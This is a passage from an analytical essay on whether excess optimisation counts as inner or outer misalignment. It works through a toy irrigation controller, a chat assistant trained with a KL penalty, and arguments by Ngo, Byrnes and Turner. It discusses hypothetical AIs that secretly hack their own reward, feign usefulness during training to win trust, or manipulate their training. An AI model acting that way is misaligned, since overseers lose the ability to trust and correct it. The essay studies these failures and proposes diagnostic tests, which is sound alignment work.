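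Classified by cause, all three floods are inner misalignment if the supply never exceeded ten units in training and the designers could score only the water level. As with the smaller tank, swapping one formula for another would have changed nothing. If the supply reached 100 units in training, floods earned full marks under the unlimited and capped rewards, and correcting the scores on those mornings would have prevented them. The peaked reward already deducted 90 points for such a flood, so something other than the reward must have caused it. In *Outer vs inner misalignment*, Ngo expects outer failures to be more common when the new environment resembles training and inner ones when it is very different, and the last two columns fit this pattern.

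He prefers another definition, based on the network's internal representations. A *goal* here is an internal representation of some feature of outcomes that correlates strongly with the policy's estimates of how good those outcomes are. It is a *final goal* if the correlation stays strong when other features are held constant. An engineer could check whether the controller's estimates keep rising as water increases past ten units while the state of the crops stays the same. If they do, the controller values water for its own sake, even if it has always earned the full capped reward.

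This would show which goal the controller pursues, but not whether the reward or the learning process is responsible for it. To decide that, Ngo again asks whether different training rewards would have prevented the controller from learning the goal. He accepts that this definition is less precise than the behavioural one. Researchers have found neurons in a game-playing agent that respond to events such as a teammate holding the flag, but he notes that nobody knows exactly how such representations affect behaviour.

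### The case for the label

Designers can limit how much of an outcome they ask for by writing a bound into the reward, penalising departures from a starting model, or weighting outcomes against each other. The argument for calling excess optimisation "inner misalignment" is that a policy that ignores any of these limits is pursuing something other than the objective it was trained on.

The argument is strongest when the reward includes a bound. Under the peaked reward, 100 units is clearly worse than ten, and stating the designers' wishes more accurately would not fix the flood, because the formula already expresses them.

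When the chat assistant is trained with a penalty weight of one, the intended policy, with strengths of one for both examples and caveats, scores higher on the full training objective than a policy with both strengths at four. If the reward is multiplied by four and the penalty stays the same, the intended policy scores 5.63 and the excessive one 6.65. The excessive assistant therefore behaves as if each example and caveat were worth four times as much as the developers set. That is a different objective because it reverses the order of the two policies.

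But developers seldom want a KL penalty for its own sake. If they lower its weight from 1 to 0.25 after training, a policy that optimised too far under the old weight becomes optimal, even though it behaves exactly as before. Defenders of the label "inner misalignment" can fairly reply that any comparison changes when the standard changes, but this dependence makes the label a poor name for a defect in the assistant. The label fits much more clearly when a policy ignores a bound that the designers care about than when it ignores a penalty they added as a precaution.

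### The case against it

The controller trained on the unlimited reward does what it was trained to do. Moving from ten units to 100 earns it 90 more points and closes the gap between its behaviour and its reward, but it also floods the fields. People who call every excess "inner misalignment" will look for a fault in this controller, although it has none relative to its reward.

Byrnes gives an example in which better inner alignment is bad. His hypothetical brain-like AI chooses plans using a learned estimate of how much reward each would bring, and training keeps correcting the estimate. Suppose the AI considers secretly hacking its own reward system and setting the reward to the maximum. This plan really would bring a lot of reward, so an update that raises the AI's estimate for it makes the estimate more accurate. Byrnes defines inner alignment for such a system as agreement between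 the learned estimate and the reward. By that definition the update improves inner alignment, but he still doesn't want the update. He would judge each update by whether it brings the AI's estimates closer to what the designers intended, without separating inner from outer alignment.

Turner's *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two* (2022) describes a human case of the same kind. Doctors placed an electrode in a woman's thalamus to relieve chronic pain and gave her a device to control the current. She found the stimulation erotic and pressed the button for whole days, neglecting her family and hygiene, until she had an open sore on the finger she used. Turner takes this as an example of what happens when someone optimises human reward circuitry fairly competently. The case involves one patient and a device that bypassed the usual causes of reward, so it is weak evidence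 about ordinary motivation, but it illustrates how a closer fit to a reward signal can badly damage the rest of a person's life.

In these examples, closing an inner gap can do harm because the reward can rise without any improvement in what it was meant to measure. That doesn't show that the gap was never there. The examples also don't apply to the controller trained on the peaked reward. If that reward's formula measures the true water level, a controller that fits it better stops flooding the fields.

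Learned reward models make it harder to separate inner from outer misalignment. Suppose human raters judge every answer correctly, a reward model learns from their ratings, and a chat assistant then exploits the reward model's mistakes on unfamiliar answers. If the training reward is the score the reward model computes, the assistant is optimising a faulty reward, so the failure is outer. But the reward model is itself a trained network that generalised badly from correct ratings, so someone could treat it and the assistant as a single system trained on the raters' judgements and call the same failure inner. The proxy overoptimisation that Gao and colleagues measured can be described either way, although their proxies learned from a gold reward model instead of people.

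### Two stories about one failure

Some critics think the question has no useful answer because researchers don't apply the labels consistently. In an informal quiz, more than ten full-time alignment researchers considered an AI system that writes changes to a program and earns reward when human programmers approve them. The programmers always judge correctly in training. After release, the system forces people to spend all day approving useless changes. Most of the researchers called this outer misalignment. In a second version, the system had noticed it was in training and wrote useful changes only to win the programmers' trust. Almost everyone called that inner misalignment.

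The second version only adds a fact to the first. If that fact makes the failure clearly inner, the failure in the first version can't have been clearly outer. The researchers may have assumed that a story involves no deception unless it mentions some. At least one reader defended the answers, arguing that without the extra fact, a fault in the reward was more likely.

The quiz also shows why comparing a policy with its reward is harder outside a toy example. If the system was rewarded for useful changes, as judged by a programmer, it has departed from its reward. If it was rewarded for getting a programmer to click "approve", it still earns high reward. Both descriptions fit everything that happened in training. A formula for water levels doesn't have this problem, because anyone can calculate its value at 100. But if inspectors had scored the reservoir by pressing a button, whether the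 flood earns high reward would depend on whether "reward" means a correct judgement or a press of the button.

If we judge the feedback instead of the objective, the classification depends on what counts as good feedback. If good feedback means rewarding useful changes, the programmers gave good feedback throughout, and both stories describe inner misalignment. If it means rewarding useful changes that the system made for honest reasons, the programmers in the second story were rewarding a trick, and that failure is outer misalignment.

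A more basic objection to scoring behaviour in situations that training never reached is that those scores had no effect on the policy. If no training morning had more than ten units, the peaked formula never produced its score of −90, so it seems odd to use that score to determine what kind of failure the flood is.

This is right about causes. But engineers can use the score to predict what would happen if they added mornings with plenty of water to the training and kept the formula. The unlimited reward would reinforce the flood, the capped reward would do nothing about it, and the peaked reward would discourage it. This is useful to know beforehand, whatever caused the flood.

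Looking for the cause is also difficult, because there may be more than one. The table shows how much water the controller puts in after the new main opens, assuming that learning settles on "leave the valve open" whenever that scores as well as the alternatives.

| Reward | At most 10 units in training | Up to 100 units in training |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | 100 | 100 |
| Peaked | 100 | 10 |

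For the controller that trained on the unlimited reward with at most ten units, preventing the flood requires both correcting the reward and increasing the supply on training mornings. Either change alone leaves the flood as it was, so neither the reward nor the training mornings can be singled out as the cause. In the top right and bottom left cells, a single correction is enough, and an engineer can tell from the label what to correct.

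### Can every failure be an outer one?

Another argument starts from the definition that a reward is outer-aligned only if every policy that does best in training also does well in deployment. "Leave the valve open" earned the highest possible score on every training morning with at most ten units, under all three formulas, and then flooded the fields. All three floods are therefore outer misalignment on this definition, whereas Ngo's classification by cause made them all inner. The only remaining inner failures are cases where the training algorithm fails to find the best policy, for instance because a mesa-optimiser manipulates its own training.

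Ngo objected that no training environment matches deployment exactly or contains every danger, so this definition would make practically every problem an outer alignment problem. He thought it treated the choice of environments as part of the choice of objective. The argument's proponent replied that this follows from definitions others had proposed, and later attributed much of the dispute to people using "inner alignment" for any failure to generalise, whether or not the system contained an optimiser.

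Hubinger's own later definition, which *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two* quotes, doesn't refer to the training environment. An objective is outer-aligned if all models that are optimal under it "in the limit of perfect optimization and unlimited data" are aligned. The unlimited data include the situations found in deployment. The peaked reward is outer-aligned, because every optimal controller fills the reservoir to ten. The unlimited reward is not, and neither is the capped reward, because a controller that fills the reservoir to 100 is optimal under it. Of these definitions, this one classifies the capped reward most clearly, and it can be applied without inspecting the controller.

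The definition is harder to apply when doing better in one situation means doing worse in another. Suppose a controller can't distinguish dry mornings, which need ten units, from wet ones, which need two, and loses a point for every unit of error. Its best fixed level is ten if most mornings are dry and two if most are wet. Assuming unlimited data doesn't settle what proportion of the mornings are dry. Turner raises this problem, and adds that an agent's choices affect what it experiences. For example, someone who loves sweets and refuses to see a dentist will never collect data from dental visits.

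Like Turner's post, *On the Confusion between Inner and Outer Misalignment* finds an unstated assumption behind these disputes. It considers whether designers should have to tell a system not to kidnap people. They expect the training process to take care of that for a narrow system without any special data, but they may expect the reward to cover it for a general one. The paper proposes deciding beforehand what the reward function must cover and what the training process must. If the farm's designers decide that the reward must specify how much water is enough, the unlimited and capped rewards have both failed, and the peaked one has succeeded.

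*On the Confusion between Inner and Outer Misalignment* also contains a weaker standard for outer alignment, which requires the outcome to be good only if this particular AI maximises the reward as well as it can, not if an arbitrarily powerful optimiser does. By this standard, the unlimited reward is safe for a controller on a pipe that can never deliver more than ten units. Connecting the new main makes the same reward outer-misaligned. The standard suits engineers who know what their system can do, but they would have to check the reward again with every upgrade.

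### Turner's objection to the whole plan

Turner criticises the strategy of building aligned AI by expressing what people want in a reward or loss function, training the AI on it, and getting the AI to care only about maximising it. He thinks every step is either needlessly hard or rests on an unnecessary assumption.

Suppose the designers want diamonds and train an AI to maximise an evaluator's estimate of how many diamonds a plan will produce. If training succeeds, the AI's goal is high estimates rather than diamonds. It will look for plans that fool the evaluator, and Turner is 95% confident that plans which score well for irrelevant reasons will exist. An AI with better inner alignment will search harder for such plans.

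He would treat reward as a chisel, which doesn't have to resemble the statue it carves. A dog trainer, for example, may give treats for lifting the front paws without wanting a dog that does this for its own sake. On the farm, an engineer might use the unlimited reward just long enough to teach the controller to open the valve. If the controller ends up with a firm habit of stopping at ten, it has an inner gap of 90 points, and nobody should want to close that gap.

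Turner also argues from human values. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his friends isn't trying to activate his brain's reward circuitry, though that circuitry helped form his loyalty. Turner concludes that human values are themselves inner alignment failures. If so, anyone who insists on eliminating such failures rules out the only process known to have produced human values. He anticipates the objection that engineers didn't build planes with flapping wings. He replies that if people had turned out to be aligned with their reward circuitry, he would have counted it in favour of dividing alignment into inner and outer, so he has to count the opposite against it. He estimates this evidence at about one bit, enough to double the odds, which seems reasonable for an argument from a single species.

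Turner's imagined opponent also says that engineers can control rewards much better than they can control what a network comes to value. Turner accepts this, and he agrees that someone training a chess program should simply reward winning, because chess has an exact winning condition that a program can check. One reader agreed with his account of how training works but concluded, more gloomily, that designers have even less control over the result than they thought. Turner doesn't really answer this, because he deliberately offers no replacement plan in the essay.

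For the flooded reservoir, Turner's account explains more than the reward formulas do. With at most ten units available, training strengthened the habit of leaving the valve open, and would have done so under any of the three formulas. But the account gives no reason to call 100 units excessive, a judgement that comes from the designers' intention. An engineer who wants to correct the habit also still has to know what score the next flood will get. The reward can therefore still be used to measure what a policy does, even if we give up the idea that the policy ought to adopt it as a goal.

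Byrnes takes a middle position. He agrees with Turner that nobody should expect to solve the inner and outer problems separately. But when the reward depends only on a system's outward behaviour, he finds it useful to ask whether training rewarded the wrong behaviour or rewarded the right behaviour done for the wrong reasons. This distinction gives much the same answers about the floods as Ngo's classification by cause.

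### Failing to generalise and failing to specify

In the comments on *A misalignment taxonomy*, a commenter and the post's author disagreed about how much designers count as having "specified". The commenter wanted to treat a bias in the training updates as an outer failure. The author replied that, by the same reasoning, any inner failure is a failure to specify the right training regime, and so preferred the usual definitions, which compare the objective with the intention (outer) and the AI with the objective (inner).

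The reply is sound but limited. Designers choose the reward, the training mornings, the size of the network, the update rule and when training stops. If all of these count as the specification, every flood is a specification failure, and the term no longer helps anyone decide what to change. Someone could equally argue that every failure is a failure to generalise, because the unlimited reward was only a hint and a cleverer learner would have realised that farmers don't want floods.

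Those definitions avoid both extremes, but they only work if the objective has a definite value at 100 units. The three formulas do, but a set of approvals from programmers may not, as the quiz shows. Even with a formula, such as the capped reward, it can be unclear whether an AI that prefers one full-scoring level to another departs from its objective.

Ngo avoids part of this problem by counting behaviour as a failure only if it is undesirable. This excludes the controller that was trained on the unlimited reward but stops at ten, which it would be perverse to call a failure.

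One drawback of this requirement is that the label depends on what the operator wants. If a neighbouring fish farm wants 100 units, the same controller, trained on the same formula, is aligned on one farm and an outer failure on the other. The requirement can also hide a fault that later training will expose. The controller that stops at ten has 90 points left to gain, and another month of training on the same reward could teach it to collect them. An engineer should therefore record separately whether the behaviour is acceptable and how far it is from what the reward favours, since Ngo's labels combine the two.

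### Unbiased and selective excess

The controller discussed so far could overdo only one outcome. When there are several, it matters whether the policy's excess is unbiased, meaning equal across outcomes, or selective. Unbiased excess keeps the relative weights that the reward gave the outcomes, so it looks like obedience carried too far, while selective excess changes those weights.

The difference can be measured for the chat assistant. At any given KL divergence from the reference model, a policy's average reward has a maximum. The table compares three assistants' average rewards with that maximum, when an example and a caveat each earn one point.

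| Assistant | Strengths for examples and caveats | KL divergence | Average reward | Highest reward at that divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | 1 and 1 | 0.22 | 1.46 | 1.46 |
| Unbiased excess | 4 and 4 | 1.21 | 1.96 | 1.96 |
| Selective excess | 4 and 0 | 0.60 | 1.48 | 1.73 |

The assistant with unbiased excess gets as much reward as any policy can at its distance from the reference model. It moved in the right direction but too far, and it would be exactly optimal if the penalty weight were smaller. The assistant with selective excess would not be optimal under any penalty weight, because it could have earned 0.25 more reward at the same distance by dividing its effort between examples and caveats.

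This is a good reason to answer the section's question differently for unbiased and selective excess. Unbiased excess is inner misalignment only if the penalty, or some other limit, counts as part of the objective. Selective excess departs from both the reward and the full objective whatever the penalty weight, so the label fits it much better. Ngo's behavioural test can miss selective excess if the intended assistant's score is the threshold for high reward. It is fairer to compare the policy's reward with what a policy could have earned at the same distance.

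The conclusion about selective excess depends on the reward having the right weights. If the developers had mistakenly given four points for an example and none for a caveat, strengths of four and zero would be optimal with a penalty weight of one, and the fault would be in the reward. Lopsided frequencies alone aren't enough evidence either, as the choice between code and diagrams showed.

When targets are bounded, excess optimisation cannot be defended on the grounds that it is unbiased. Suppose two reservoirs each have a reward that peaks at ten units. A controller that puts twenty units in each loses twenty points in total, while one that puts twenty in the first and ten in the second loses ten. Both depart from the reward, but the controller that overfills both reservoirs equally departs further. Judging by the scores in the prompt, the BioBlue runs in which a model kept one level near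 its target and overfilled the other resemble the second case.

### Tests that separate the diagnoses

The label matters only if it changes what somebody does next. Three tests can help an engineer who has the original reward and can retrain the controller. The table gives the simplest interpretation of each result for a controller that overfills the reservoir.

| Test | Result | Likely fault | First remedy to try |
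|---|---|---|---|
| Score 10 and 100 with the original reward | 100 scores higher | The reward favours excess | Write a limit into the reward |
| Score 10 and 100 with the original reward | They score the same | The reward ignores excess | Deduct points above ten |
| Score 10 and 100 with the original reward | 100 scores lower | The policy departs from the reward | Train on mornings with more water |
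| Correct the reward and retrain | The flood stops | The old training rewards | Keep the corrected reward |
| Correct the reward and retrain | The flood continues | The training mornings or the learning process | Vary the mornings, then change the learner |
| Train for longer | The excess grows | The reward favours excess | Stop earlier while correcting the reward |
| Train for longer | The excess shrinks | Training was incomplete | Continue training |
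| Train for longer | Nothing changes | Training never penalises the excess | Add mornings on which it loses reward |

The engineer should score the behaviour first, because this is the easiest test and needs no retraining. If the score comes from a learned reward model, however, people should judge some of the cases afresh, because the model may misjudge an unfamiliar flood, and that kind of error may have caused the problem. When ten and 100 score the same, the gamble between the sound and faulty valves can show whether the controller seeks more water than the reward gives credit for. A controller that chooses the faulty valve needs retraining as well as a better formula.

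Correcting the reward and retraining is the test that comes closest to Ngo's question about causes. The engineer has to restart from the original starting model, because if training continues from the flooding controller, a flood that persists might mean only that the habit has become hard to remove. Repeating the original training with the old reward also helps, since two runs can differ by chance. If the correction fails, that doesn't show the old reward was right. The controller trained on the unlimited reward with at most ten units keeps flooding after the formula has changed, yet the old formula was wrong and would have caused trouble as soon as more water was available in training. In CoinRun, by contrast, the reward was right all along, and adding a few levels with the coin somewhere else largely fixed the behaviour.

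Longer training can reveal differences between rewards that produce identical behaviour at first. Suppose water is plentiful, training starts at six units, and each step moves the level by one unit in whichever direction raises the reward. After four steps, controllers with the unlimited, capped and peaked rewards have all reached ten. After eight, the controller with the unlimited reward is at fourteen and the other two are still at ten. Someone who stopped at the fourth step would have three satisfactory controllers and would not know that one of them had a dangerous reward. Stopping there is a usable stopgap, but the reward would still be faulty for whoever trains the controller next.

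When an assistant is rewarded for several outcomes, developers should judge the effect of longer training on each outcome separately. If caveats catch up with examples, the assistant had simply learned to give examples faster, and more training may be enough. If caveats fall further behind, developers can check the reward weights, or give credit for examples only in answers that also contain the caveats they need. A heavier KL penalty makes sense mainly for unbiased excess.

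Outside testers of a commercial model can't run any of these tests, because they don't have access to the reward and can't retrain the model. They can offer the model choices like the one between the two valves, with a stated limit on how much is useful, and see whether it gives up a guaranteed success for a chance of getting more than anyone needs. That would be evidence about what the model pursues, but it wouldn't show whether training had rewarded it.
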